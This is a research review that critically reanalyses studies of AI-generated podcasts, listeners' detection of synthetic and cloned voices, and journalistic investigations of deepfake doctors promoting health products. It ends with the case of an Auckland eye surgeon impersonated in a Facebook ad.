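The analysis in *From SERPs to Sound* does not support its main finding, that people changed their attitudes more when they heard the podcast before using the results page. Such an effect would matter for search engines that put an audio summary above their links.

The statistical model predicts a person's attitude at each of the three moments. Leaving out the parts for slant, topic and individual differences, it looks like this:

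attitude = a + b₁ × first + b₂ × second + order × (c₀ + c₁ × first + c₂ × second)

Here "order" is 1 for people who saw the results page first and 0 for people who heard the podcast first. "First" is 0 at the start and becomes 1 once people finish whichever they received first. "Second" becomes 1 once they finish both.

At the start, "first" and "second" are both 0, so the two groups differ in the model only by c₀, the difference in their attitudes before anyone had heard or read anything. An effect of order on attitude change could appear only in c₁ or c₂.

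The effect Wang and colleagues report is c₀, which was −0.376 (p = .034). They found no significant interaction between order and change, so neither c₁ nor c₂ was significant. They write that order "primarily influenced baseline attitudes", but the order of two things cannot influence an attitude that people reported before either of them. Random assignment probably happened to put people with slightly more favourable attitudes in the podcast-first group. A difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 30 experiments.

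Order also made almost no difference in the raw results. Attitudes stayed the same for 41.6% of people who heard the podcast first and 41.2% of those who saw the results page first, while 17.7% and 15.4%, respectively, switched sides. The reported overall effect size was d = 0.10 in favour of the podcast-first group, half of what researchers usually call small.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest order effect. An earlier master's thesis by Junjie Wang, the paper's first author, compared results pages with AI-generated podcasts and found no significant difference in attitude change. So far there is no good evidence that hearing the podcast first makes it more persuasive.

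When Wang and colleagues asked participants how they preferred to learn about a topic, 58% chose the podcast and results page together, 24% the podcast alone and 19% the results page alone. Participants described podcasts as engaging and easy to remember, but complained that they could not check the sources.

### Telling listeners that the hosts are synthetic

The German experiment by Hebbel-Seeger is the only one of these studies that varied whether listeners knew the hosts were synthetic. All 60 participants heard the same NotebookLM conversation, cut to five and a half minutes. The conversation was about AI-generated videos in higher education and drew on a text Hebbel-Seeger had co-written. One group was told that AI had made the conversation. The other was told nothing about its origin, on the assumption that they would take the hosts for people.

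Afterwards, participants rated the hosts' trustworthiness and expertise, their own confidence in the content, and how much they felt they needed to check the facts. Only the ratings of the need to check differed significantly (p = .038). Hebbel-Seeger concluded that people who knew about the AI felt less need to check. If there were no real effects, four independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

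A bigger problem is that, according to a note in the results table, 1 meant "fully agree" and 5 meant "fully disagree". If the note is right, a higher average means less agreement, and all four differences are in the opposite direction from the one Hebbel-Seeger describes.

| Question | Average if told about AI | Average if not told | Effect of disclosure in the author's reading | Effect if the note is right |
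|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' trustworthiness | 3.11 | 2.68 | Higher | Lower |
| Hosts' expertise | 3.43 | 3.14 | Higher | Lower |
| Confidence in accuracy | 3.00 | 2.57 | Higher | Lower |
| Need to check facts | 2.00 | 2.57 | Lower | Higher |

The results are coherent under both readings, because disclosure made people either more trusting on every question or less trusting on every question. If it made them less trusting, the results would agree with most of the research on AI labels that Hebbel-Seeger reviews, and there would be no surprising result to explain.

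Hebbel-Seeger's earlier draft, dated 17 April 2026, does not settle the matter. It describes the differences in the same way but has no table and does not give the direction of the scale. The note may be a mistake introduced with the table, or it may be correct and Hebbel-Seeger may have misread the scale from the beginning. The note is plausible because German surveys often use 1 for full agreement, just as 1 is the best grade in German schools. Until someone checks the scale's direction in the original questionnaire, the experiment should not count as evidence that disclosure raises trust, or as support for the machine heuristic, which predicts that it will.

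The two versions also differ in how strongly they present the result. The April draft called it "above-chance support" for the hypothesis that people give more credit to audio they know is AI-generated. The later version calls it tentative and says it could be due to chance, which is much fairer.

Both versions say that participants were randomly assigned, but also list incomplete randomisation as a limitation. The later version adds that the survey software gave each person an equal chance of joining either group. If the software worked as described, there is no obvious reason to list that limitation.

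The sample was also unusual, because student assistants recruited participants from among people they knew, and 52 of the 60 described their familiarity with generative AI as high or very high. Some of those who received no information may have recognised NotebookLM's hosts, which would make the two groups more alike.

Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) reports on a much larger industry test, in which the research company Crowd React Media played short radio announcements to 1,326 weekly radio listeners. Half heard a professional voice actor, and half heard an AI-generated voice read the same scripts. The human and synthetic voices scored almost the same for trust, energy and likability.

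This is better evidence than the German study on whether a synthetic voice reduces trust when nobody draws attention to it. But one announcement promoted a gas-card giveaway and the other was a Mother's Day reminder, so listeners had little to disbelieve. Similar ratings would be less surprising here than for a synthetic doctor discussing a drug trial.

People are less accepting of AI hosts when researchers ask about them directly. Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio* describes research in which several respondents said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had believed was human turned out to be AI. It also cites a survey in which 47% of listeners said they would be less likely to keep listening to a favourite podcast if it introduced AI voices.

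The two results are compatible. The survey asked people to imagine a change to a programme they already liked, perhaps because they felt they knew its host, whereas the radio test asked people to judge a voice they didn't know. People also predict their own behaviour poorly, so the 47% is better evidence of disapproval than of how many would stop listening. A listener who makes an Audio Overview has no earlier host to miss and may not mind the synthetic voices at all.

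### What students learn from AI hosts

Much of the research on AI-generated podcasts comes from education and usually tests whether they help students. *AI-generated podcasts* describes most articles about NotebookLM's podcasts as enthusiastic recommendations for teaching or patient education, though some warn about errors. The education studies show whether listeners absorb what synthetic hosts tell them, but cannot show whether the hosts change contested beliefs.

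In *PAIGE*, Do, Shafqat and colleagues (2024) turned textbook chapters on three subjects into podcasts and tested them with 180 American college students. Some students read the textbook, some heard a general podcast, and some heard one tailored to their major, interests and learning style. Students enjoyed the podcasts more than the textbook. The tailored version also improved learning, but only in some subjects. If each student took part in only one of the nine combinations of subject and format, each combination had only about 20 students, so differences between subjects could easily be due to chance. Do and Shafqat were also affiliated with Google, and Shafqat worked on NotebookLM.

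A human expert records one explanation for everybody, while the software can tailor separate programmes for a nurse and an engineer. If the result holds up, tailoring would help people explain things honestly, but people spreading false claims could use it too. In text conversations, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving an AI information about the person it was trying to persuade made it only slightly more persuasive.

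Studies in real courses follow students for longer, but they have weaker controls. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes Rezvani's research on an American information systems course. Exam scores were higher in a semester when students had NotebookLM podcasts and study guides than in a semester without them. The two semesters had different students, and the study guides may have helped more than the podcasts did. Students who used the podcasts more also did better, but motivated students probably use all study materials more.

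*Ears for examinations* followed medical students at two centres who revised with AI-generated podcasts that teachers had checked. At the centre where students listened intensively, scores rose by dz = 0.55, but the gain tended to fade. At the other centre, where students spread out their listening, gains were moderate and lasted better. The dz figure is the average improvement divided by the spread of individual improvements, so it is not directly comparable with an effect size for the difference between two groups. The researchers did not assign students at random, and some of the improvement may have come from other revision.

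A podcast can only teach students who choose to listen, so experiments that assign everyone to listen may measure its effect on people who wouldn't hear it in practice. In *AI-Generated Podcasts as a Supplemental Pharmacology Learning Tool*, teachers posted a podcast about drugs for Parkinson's disease alongside the lecture slides for 175 medical students. Only 25 downloaded the podcast, while 168 downloaded the slides.

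In most of these courses, someone knowledgeable had checked the audio or chosen its source documents, a sensible precaution that means the results describe AI with expert supervision. *Verified, not generated* points out that earlier research had not varied who checks the material or whether students know about the checking. Students who trust a teacher's podcast may be trusting the teacher, and would be less well protected when they hear a similar podcast that no teacher has vetted.

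A forthcoming trial should allow a cleaner comparison between AI and human production. Its protocol, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-produced podcasts derived from Cochrane PLSs*, uses podcasts based on plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to *AI Health Podcasts* (2026), an account of the protocol, 458 adults will hear three short episodes, made either with AI tools under human supervision or entirely by people, without being told which.

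After each episode, listeners will answer ten questions about its content. The trial has a non-inferiority design, which means it aims to show that the AI-assisted version is not unacceptably worse than the human one. The researchers will accept the AI-assisted version only if the margin of error rules out a deficit of more than one point out of ten. They will also measure trust, which makes this one of the few planned studies to compare trust in human and AI-assisted podcasts when listeners do not know which they are hearing.

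The same team has already run a similar trial with written summaries, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, which randomised 465 people. *AI Health Podcasts* reports that readers understood and trusted the AI-assisted summaries about as much as the human-generated ones. But human reviewers had to correct critical numerical errors in the AI-assisted summaries before the researchers could use them. Readers judged only the corrected versions, so the trial cannot show whether they would have noticed the errors.

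Training may help listeners notice more. In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, pharmacy students presented a research paper and then critically appraised an AI-generated podcast about it. They found things to improve and became more aware of the limits of such material, though many were still willing to use it. But these students already knew the paper, and most people could not do the same exercise because they listen to a podcast when they have not read the source.

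### Repeated listening, delayed effects and stated credentials

The experiments on belief and trust used a single programme, so they cannot show how people respond to hearing the same synthetic hosts every day. Repeated listening could build a parasocial relationship, or it could make the hosts' habits tiresome and their mistakes easier to spot. Students in the course studies may have heard the hosts for months, but the researchers measured exam results and podcast use. A better test would give people daily programmes for several weeks, then include the same false claim in a programme with either the familiar hosts or new ones. Researchers would need to correct the claim afterwards. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot shows that they can keep people involved for that long.

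It is also unknown how long the effects of a podcast last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a little over a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, but nobody has published a comparable figure for belief after an AI-generated podcast. The sunscreen experiment would be a good one to extend, because something like the sleeper effect could make an inoculation that looks fairly successful on the day almost useless a month later. The retention scores in *Ears for examinations* do not measure lasting belief, since listeners can remember what a host said without believing it.

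The biggest omission for research on synthetic experts is that the experiments on belief and disclosure did not vary whether the hosts claimed to be experts. NotebookLM's standard hosts do not claim to be doctors or professors, but listeners may assume they have credentials anyway. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) describes a study in which ten researchers heard NotebookLM podcasts about their own papers, without being told beforehand that AI had made them. Some assumed that the hosts had a background in nursing or medicine, although the researchers knew the material well and several of the ten had noticed inaccuracies or misused medical terms. A stated title might therefore add less than one would expect.

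The podcasts in *AI-Generated Podcasts as a Supplemental Pharmacology Learning Tool* came closer to using a stated credential. Teachers had NotebookLM write a dialogue between a "faculty expert" and a student, and told it to name the real instructor as the resource person. They also labelled the file as AI audio. This was a feasibility study and did not compare the podcasts with versions that left out the instructor's name.

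The missing experiment would be easy to set up. Everyone would hear the same script in the same voices, but the introduction would call the guest either "Dr Patel, a dermatologist" or just "Patel". Half of each group would also learn that the guest was synthetic. The researchers would then ask listeners whether they believed the claims, as well as whether they trusted the guest.

Recruiting enough participants would be difficult. If the title raises belief by 0.2 standard deviations when listeners do not know about the AI, and disclosure removes that effect completely, researchers would need about 3,100 people across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If disclosure only halved the effect, they would need about 12,500. The sunscreen experiment had 500 participants, and the German one had 60.

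## Tests of whether listeners recognise synthetic voices

Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic gives them new information only if they haven't already noticed. To test whether people notice, researchers who study voice fraud play short recordings, usually about half of them fake, and ask listeners whether each voice is real. Someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy on fakes alone can be misleading, because a listener who calls every voice fake will identify all the fakes but misjudge every real voice.

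### Early tests

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 speakers of English or Mandarin on voices from VITS, an openly available speech model. Those who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real recordings. Others heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but people seldom have the real version to compare. Mai pointed out in Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* (2023) that the technology was already dated when the results came out.

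Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, asked 501 people to judge whether speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or invented. The speakers' delivery was evidently a better clue than their words, since participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 81% when they heard the audio, and 85–86% when they watched video with sound.

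The 81% result is weak evidence about synthetic voices, though, because actors imitated the presidents in that experiment. In a later experiment with video, people recognised 83% of the fakes when an actor supplied the voice, but 72% when text-to-speech software did. Most listeners also know how both presidents sound, an advantage they wouldn't have with an unfamiliar professor.

### Newer voices and clones

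The largest test so far is an online game that Müller and Choong (2026) describe in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Its 1,768 players judged whether each clip was real or fake, with fakes drawn from 138 synthesis systems, and learned the right answer after each one. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to recognise, and players identified 61.3% of them.

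Cloned voices can be even harder to recognise as synthetic. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 Americans. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as AI-generated and 67.4% of the real voices as real. They did better with longer clips and unscripted answers. The average clip lasted about five seconds, so people might do better with a whole podcast.

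Barrington and colleagues also played pairs of clips to another 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely said so about two different people with similar voices. This is probably the more relevant result for a fake of a well-known cardiologist, because the listener is likely to ask who is speaking rather than whether the voice is human.

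*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) reports that clones passed as human more often than generic synthetic voices did. One group of 50 listeners called 58% of ElevenLabs clones human, compared with 62% of real voices, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 heard generic ElevenLabs voices, which weren't copied from any particular person, and called 41% of them human, compared with 81% of real voices. An invented expert with a generic voice should therefore be easier to recognise as synthetic than a clone. But someone inventing an expert could also clone an unknown person's voice and give it a false name.

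In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same clones and real voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. The listeners were right 54% of the time, slightly but significantly better than guessing. On a five-point scale, they were only 0.09 points more confident when right than when wrong.

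Participants who said they had listened for breathing did slightly better, but Lavan and colleagues had edited the breaths out of their recordings. If Ivory and colleagues used the edited versions, the link with breathing is probably a coincidence, because they tested eight clues and one could appear to help by chance.

Listeners did worst in a small test of scam calls reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-two people judged 16 clips and were right only 37.5% of the time. The clips used two synthetic voices from Play.ht and two human speakers, so one human who read stiffly could have lowered the score considerably. Listeners relied heavily on pauses and filler words, which could not help them because the researchers had scripted the same "um"s for both the humans and the software.

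People recognise synthetic voices much better when they can compare them with someone speaking spontaneously. For *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues recorded actors improvising customer-service calls, then had six current commercial systems speak the same words. Listeners heard an actor and a system one after the other, in telephone-quality sound, and chose the one that sounded more like a real person. They chose the actor 81% of the time.

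| Test | Listeners | Synthetic voices | Correct overall (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 50 | ElevenLabs voices that copied nobody | 70% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Two Play.ht voices | 37.5% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems of many kinds | 69% |
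| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | ElevenLabs clones | 54% |
| Girard and colleagues | 99 | Six commercial systems | 81%, comparing two voices |

These results broadly support the conclusion of *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) that people can't reliably detect synthetic speech by listening alone, but no single detection rate fits all the tests. Listeners came closest to guessing when the clones read prepared sentences and the breaths and hesitations had been removed from the human recordings too, which makes the humans sound more like machines. Spontaneous speech seems harder for software to imitate, judging by the results with improvised calls and unscripted answers.

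None of these tests used a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Such a podcast gives listeners much more speech to judge, but its speech model may have been trained on real conversations, as Google's was.

### Are people becoming more suspicious of real voices?

Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the same game. Players in 2021 recognised 72.9% of the fakes, nearly the same share as in 2026. But they recognised 72.7% of the real voices, 8.6 percentage points more than in 2026. The researchers conclude that people increasingly distrust real recordings but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

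Players had become worse at telling real voices from fakes, most likely because the fakes had improved. They rejected many more real voices and caught slightly fewer fakes, whereas if they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes. The real recordings also came from different collections in the two versions, and some may have sounded odder.

In Lavan and colleagues' study, two groups heard identical human recordings, but the group whose synthetic voices were clones judged far fewer of those recordings to be human. Convincing synthetic voices can apparently make people doubt real ones within a single session, without any wider loss of trust. Listeners in that study and in Ivory and colleagues' also leaned towards answering "human" when they judged clones, which is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of recorded speech.

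Even so, mistaking real voices for fakes is a serious problem where fakes are uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and listeners perform as they did in the 2026 game. They would flag about 36 of the synthetic recordings and 341 of the 950 real ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged recordings would be fake. People may not correct for the rarity of fakes by themselves. When Groh and colleagues varied the share of invented speeches between 20% and 80%, they found no significant effect on how well people told real from fake.

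### Marking the fake parts of a recording

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked listeners to mark the parts of each clip that sounded artificial, whereas most tests ask for one judgement per clip. Of the 20 clips, five were entirely real, five were entirely synthetic and ten were real recordings with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. The synthetic speech came from five openly available systems and ElevenLabs. Each clip lasted more than ten seconds and had faint background noise.

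The researchers recruited native English speakers in the United States and analysed results from 47 of them, after rejecting many submissions that failed attention checks. Participants played the role of moderators on a social media platform. They could replay each clip as often as they liked and mark either a single moment or a longer stretch. The researchers divided the clips into 0.2-second windows and checked whether each participant had marked each window, allowing 0.2 seconds either side for slow reactions.

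| Type of speech | Share of windows that listeners marked as fake |
|---|---|
| Authentic clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Real parts of mixed clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of mixed clips | 29.3% |

Listeners correctly left 96.4% of the authentic speech unmarked, but they also failed to mark 91.7% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe this as detection "at below-chance levels", which overstates how completely the voices fooled people.

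A fully synthetic 12-second clip has 60 windows. A listener who hears a strange vowel, correctly suspects a fake and flags only that moment would mark two or three windows and score at most 5%, even though most other tests would count the answer "fake" as completely correct. The authentic clips, where listeners marked less than half as much, are a better benchmark than 50%, because listeners could mark as much or as little as they liked.

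The group's combined verdicts also look better than 8.3%. Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the markings and classed a clip as authentic if it had none, partially synthetic if they covered up to 70% of it, and fully synthetic if they covered more. By this rule, the group misjudged all five fully synthetic clips as partially synthetic. However, it marked something in all five of them and in only one of the five authentic clips. Comparing this test with the others requires knowing how many individuals marked anything in each clip.

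Participants also rated the fully synthetic voices much lower on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity (d = 1.53 for the combined rating). They seem to have heard a difference without taking it as evidence that the voices were synthetic, or at least that they were entirely synthetic.

Participants' average confidence was 71.5%, while the group's verdicts were right for 12 of the 20 clips, or 60%. Erscoi and Kinnunen call this overconfidence. They may be right, but the two percentages measure different things, because participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident in my evaluation" on a five-point scale and did not estimate how often they were right.

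The experiment also tested whether a reassuring label would make people less wary. On a random half of the trials, participants saw the message "This originates from a verified source", whether or not the clip was real. The label had no reliable overall effect on detection. Neither did two other attempts to influence trust: describing the audio as either promising new technology or the work of an attacker, and showing pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip.

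The label may still have had a modest effect. Participants marked about 3 percentage points less of the synthetic speech when a clip carried the label, with a margin of error from roughly 7 points less to 1 point more. Since they marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall, a fall of 7 points would be substantial. They also spent about half a minute less on labelled clips, perhaps because they checked them less thoroughly. All participants knew that their job was to find fakes, and a false claim of verification might do more to reassure someone who has no reason to be suspicious.

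### Training and divided attention

Brief training and practice have helped only a little. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to some participants before the test, which improved detection by less than 4%, according to Nautilus. Players in Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, and improved little after about 20. Some of this gain may have come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people reached round 50.

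In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of labelled recordings. The synthetic ones came from GPT-SoVITS, an openly available voice-cloning system. The training did not significantly improve people's ability to tell human from synthetic voices, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = .057). It made them more likely to answer "AI", perhaps because two-thirds of the training recordings were synthetic.

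After the training, recordings of electrical brain activity showed different responses to human and synthetic speech, starting about 55 milliseconds after a sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer training could teach people to use differences the brain already registers. However, the experiment had no untrained group. Everyone had judged almost 300 sentences by the second test, and that practice might have changed their brain responses even without any labelled examples.

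People often listen to podcasts while doing something else. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* by Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tests whether a second task makes cloned voices harder to detect. Thirty people first heard the real voices of four British and American newsreaders, then judged whether clips were real or clones made with TorToise, an open system. During half of the clips, they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time when they only listened and 66% when they also watched the digits, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

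This is weak evidence that distraction is harmless. A rough calculation from the reported scores suggests that a true drop of 7 points would also fit the results. The extra task was easy, and 19 of the 30 participants found that it made judging the voices no harder. Driving through a city or looking after children probably takes more attention.

The same people then judged clips accompanied by news footage that never showed the speaker, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest the footage may have helped listeners concentrate. But the video test always came last and had only eight clips per person, so practice or chance could also explain the improvement.

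### Recognising a voice and resisting its message

None of these tests measured whether people believed what they heard. Several used statements that gave listeners little to doubt, such as Lavan and colleagues' sentences about how rainbows form. A listener who mistakes a synthetic nutritionist for a real one can still reject the advice. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fake video of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than the same words in writing.

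Recognising a synthetic voice doesn't guarantee that listeners will resist it. Girard and colleagues asked a second group which of the two customer-service agents they would prefer to talk to. They chose the synthetic voice 36% of the time, although the first group had judged it the more human of the two only 19% of the time. They chose the most popular system, from Cartesia, 49% of the time, about as often as the actors. Bhatti and colleagues cite research which found that people often complied with telephone scams even after expressing suspicion.

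A voice can also sound less human without sounding less trustworthy. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated the generic synthetic voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100), though they later judged the synthetic voices less realistic. They gave the trust ratings before the researchers mentioned AI, so the result doesn't show that people still trust a voice once they know it is synthetic.

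Researchers could study how recognising a synthetic voice relates to belief by playing people a false claim, asking whether they believe it, and only then asking whether they thought the speaker was human. Asking about the speaker first would make people suspicious. But a link between the two answers would not prove that recognising the voice kept anyone from believing the claim, because disbelief can also lead people to call a voice fake. Some of Gohsen and colleagues' participants said they had judged a clip fake because its news was implausible, although the real and cloned newsreaders read the same words.

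## Reports of synthetic experts in circulation

Journalists and fact-checkers have found synthetic experts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, mostly promoting health products or remedies. These investigators can often establish that an account's doctor does not exist, and sometimes who profits. They have a much harder time finding out what viewers believed, because they see follower counts and comments but seldom speak to viewers.

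### Copied doctors and invented doctors

Fake doctors have become common enough that *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts them into types. Investigators expose invented doctors differently from copies of real ones.

Asking the real doctor can expose a copy. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* lists several such cases, including the nutrition professor Marion Nestle and the British television doctor Hilary Jones. A fake clip of Jones was still on Facebook a year after the *BMJ* reported on it, though with a fact-check label. Scammers also copied the broadcaster Michael Mosley after his death, when he could not object.

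When a doctor is invented, reporters have no real person to contact, so they check whether the doctor is licensed. RNZ's *Fake New Zealand doctors are trying to sell you GLP-1 weight loss* (2025) describes a "Dr Anna Kowalska" who offered weight-loss products on Facebook but did not appear on New Zealand's medical register. This check works only when the supposed doctor claims to practise in a particular country, and many don't. It also fails when an account uses a real doctor's name, as Science Feedback found on some French-language YouTube channels.

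### Counting the accounts

Three of the largest counts come from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Its *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identifies 232 Facebook pages and profiles that publish AI-generated health advice in English or Spanish. Together they have more than 81.5 million followers, but this total counts a person once for each page or profile they follow.

AI-generated doctors appear in videos on about 84 of the 232 accounts (36.2%). Maldita.es counts only 37 of these as posing as doctors, apparently because the rest show a doctor in some videos without claiming to be one. Other accounts feature grandparents or traditional healers, so the 81 million Facebook followers are not all followers of fake doctors.

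All 29 Spanish-language accounts with doctor avatars published misinformation about illness, and 41% made unsupported claims about cancer. One, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", claimed in a video that four fruits starve cancer cells and told viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Many did, and one thanked the doctor for the advice. Google's Gemini detected a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to videos, which is unusually good evidence of how this one was made.

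Maldita.es' *1,046 AI-generated ‘medical’ channels* (2026) covers YouTube, where fake doctors asked for subscriptions or donations, or sold guides and books. Maldita.es' *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) does the same for Instagram. Factchequeado (2026), a fact-checking site that Maldita.es co-founded, reported that 82% of a set of Spanish-language Instagram accounts were trying to sell something.

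Several of the English-language TikTok accounts that Science Feedback examined did not openly promote a product, although they may have been building an audience to sell to later. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, Science Feedback found 18 accounts in only a few hours. Sumter's *This is Medical Advice* followed 150 fake medical channels on YouTube aimed at older people.

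None of these figures measure what share of health videos come from synthetic experts. The marketing agency Hallam tried to measure this in July 2026. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026), AI-generated content appeared in 40% of top health videos on TikTok, and most of it came from accounts designed to look like real doctors. For the search "health tips", the figure was 84%, but that included videos people had made with some help from AI. The 40% may also not describe what a typical user sees, because search results differ from the videos TikTok chooses for people who aren't searching.

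### The business behind one network

Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, describes how seven newsrooms investigated who was paying for fake medical advertisements. They analysed more than 30,000 ads on Meta's platforms, obtained company records and interviewed former employees. This led them to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells health apps and supplements. The reporters found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts, as well as real doctors whose names the network had used without permission.

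Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports that more than 3,000 of the ads quoted an endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman, who appeared in at least 40 different photos, some AI-generated and others from stock libraries. This is weak evidence about synthetic voices, because the network's experts consisted mainly of names, quotations and pictures, but it does show that a fake credential can be part of a large business without any convincing audio.

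Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million in 2025, but nobody knows how much of that came from ads with fake doctors. A former marketing employee told the reporters that Facebook advertising for some individual products cost €1.5–2.5 million a month. A company would be unlikely to keep spending that much on ads that never worked. But the ads also contained dramatic promises and invented customer reviews, so the fake doctors may have added little to the ads' effect.

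Antipov (2026) reports in *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* that Kilo responded in November by suspending sales of five apps and promising to label synthetic content. Antipov also describes a test by the *Guardian* journalist Rebecca Seal, who built a supplement shop and 12 AI-generated promoters in one working day for under £100. Seal never opened the shop, so the test does not show whether the promoters could sell anything.

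| Investigator | What they examined | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Maldita.es, Facebook | 232 accounts with AI-generated health advice | 81.5 million followers |
| Maldita.es, YouTube | 1,046 channels with AI-generated doctors, in over 30 languages | 23.7 million subscribers and about 1.84 billion views |
| Maldita.es, Instagram | 250 AI-generated health profiles, in seven languages | 53 million followers |
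| Science Feedback, TikTok | 18 accounts with AI-generated doctors | Up to 14 million views for a video |
| Indicator and partners, Meta | More than 30,000 ads linked to Kilo | Shown 443 million times in the EU |

### From followers to beliefs

The totals in the table don't show how many people listened. The Facebook accounts average about 350,000 followers, yet the video about cancer-starving fruit had just over 19,000 views. TikTok and YouTube count a view of a short video as soon as it starts to play, even if the person immediately scrolls past. The 443 million ad showings come to roughly one per EU resident, but advertising systems show people the same ad repeatedly, so the number of people who saw one is far smaller.

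A person who watched a video to the end may still have disbelieved it. Viewers who typed "NATURAL" followed an instruction, which is better evidence of influence than a view, but some of the comments could be automated. Purchases would be stronger evidence, but there are only scattered reports of them. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) recounts the case of Beth Holland, an American with a painful chronic condition who paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor recommend it. She later got the money back from her credit card company.

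The reports also cover only cases that somebody noticed. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) that there are probably more cases than people hear about, because the victims are embarrassed. Popular accounts are also easier to find than obscure ones. The reports therefore probably underestimate the number of synthetic experts and overestimate the size of their typical audience.

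Researchers could estimate how many channels their searches missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals a survey missed. Two teams would search separately and compare their lists. If half of Sumter's 150 channels also appeared among Maldita.es's 1,046, the estimated total would be 1,046 × 150 / 75, or roughly 2,100. The method assumes that the searches are independent and cover the same kind of channel. Two teams that typed similar words into YouTube would tend to find the same channels, which would make the estimate too low.

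### The case of Divya Perumal

Divya Perumal is an eye surgeon in Auckland who treats glaucoma and cataracts. In early May 2026, a member of the public told her about a Facebook advertisement in which she appeared to promote a product she had supposedly developed. Jones (2026) reports in *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video* that the ad promised a "miracle cure" for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia, and had Perumal call the medical industry "a cartel".

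The ad imitated a news interview, with a clone of the journalist Mike McRoberts as the interviewer. The real McRoberts then interviewed Perumal for NBR's *Deepfake eye scam a public safety risk*. Perumal said that the figures in the ad "looked and sounded like us" but read from a script that neither Perumal nor McRoberts had written, according to mivision's *Deepfake Scam Hits NZ Ophthalmologist* (2026). The ad showed a familiar interviewer in conversation with a qualified guest, as a synthetic podcast can.

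Perumal suspects that the makers copied her from the 117 educational videos on her practice's YouTube channel. Those videos would have given them far more than the few seconds of speech that some cloning systems need.

She found it hard to get the ad removed. It ran as a "dark ad", which appears only to the people an advertiser targets, so she could not find it by searching or checking her own pages. SmarterArticles reports that Meta's complaint form asked for a post's web address, which this ad did not have. She contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies, one of which warned other eye doctors. Meta still had not removed the ad when Jones's article came out in June.

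Some patients tried to buy the product, but their banks blocked the payments as fraudulent. The sellers then pressed them to send their card details before the offer ran out. Perumal did not know of anyone who had received or used the product, and was not certain it existed. She worried most that anxious or elderly patients might stop taking the treatment that was saving their sight. In July she wrote about the case for the magazine *New Zealand Doctor*, under the headline "Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust".

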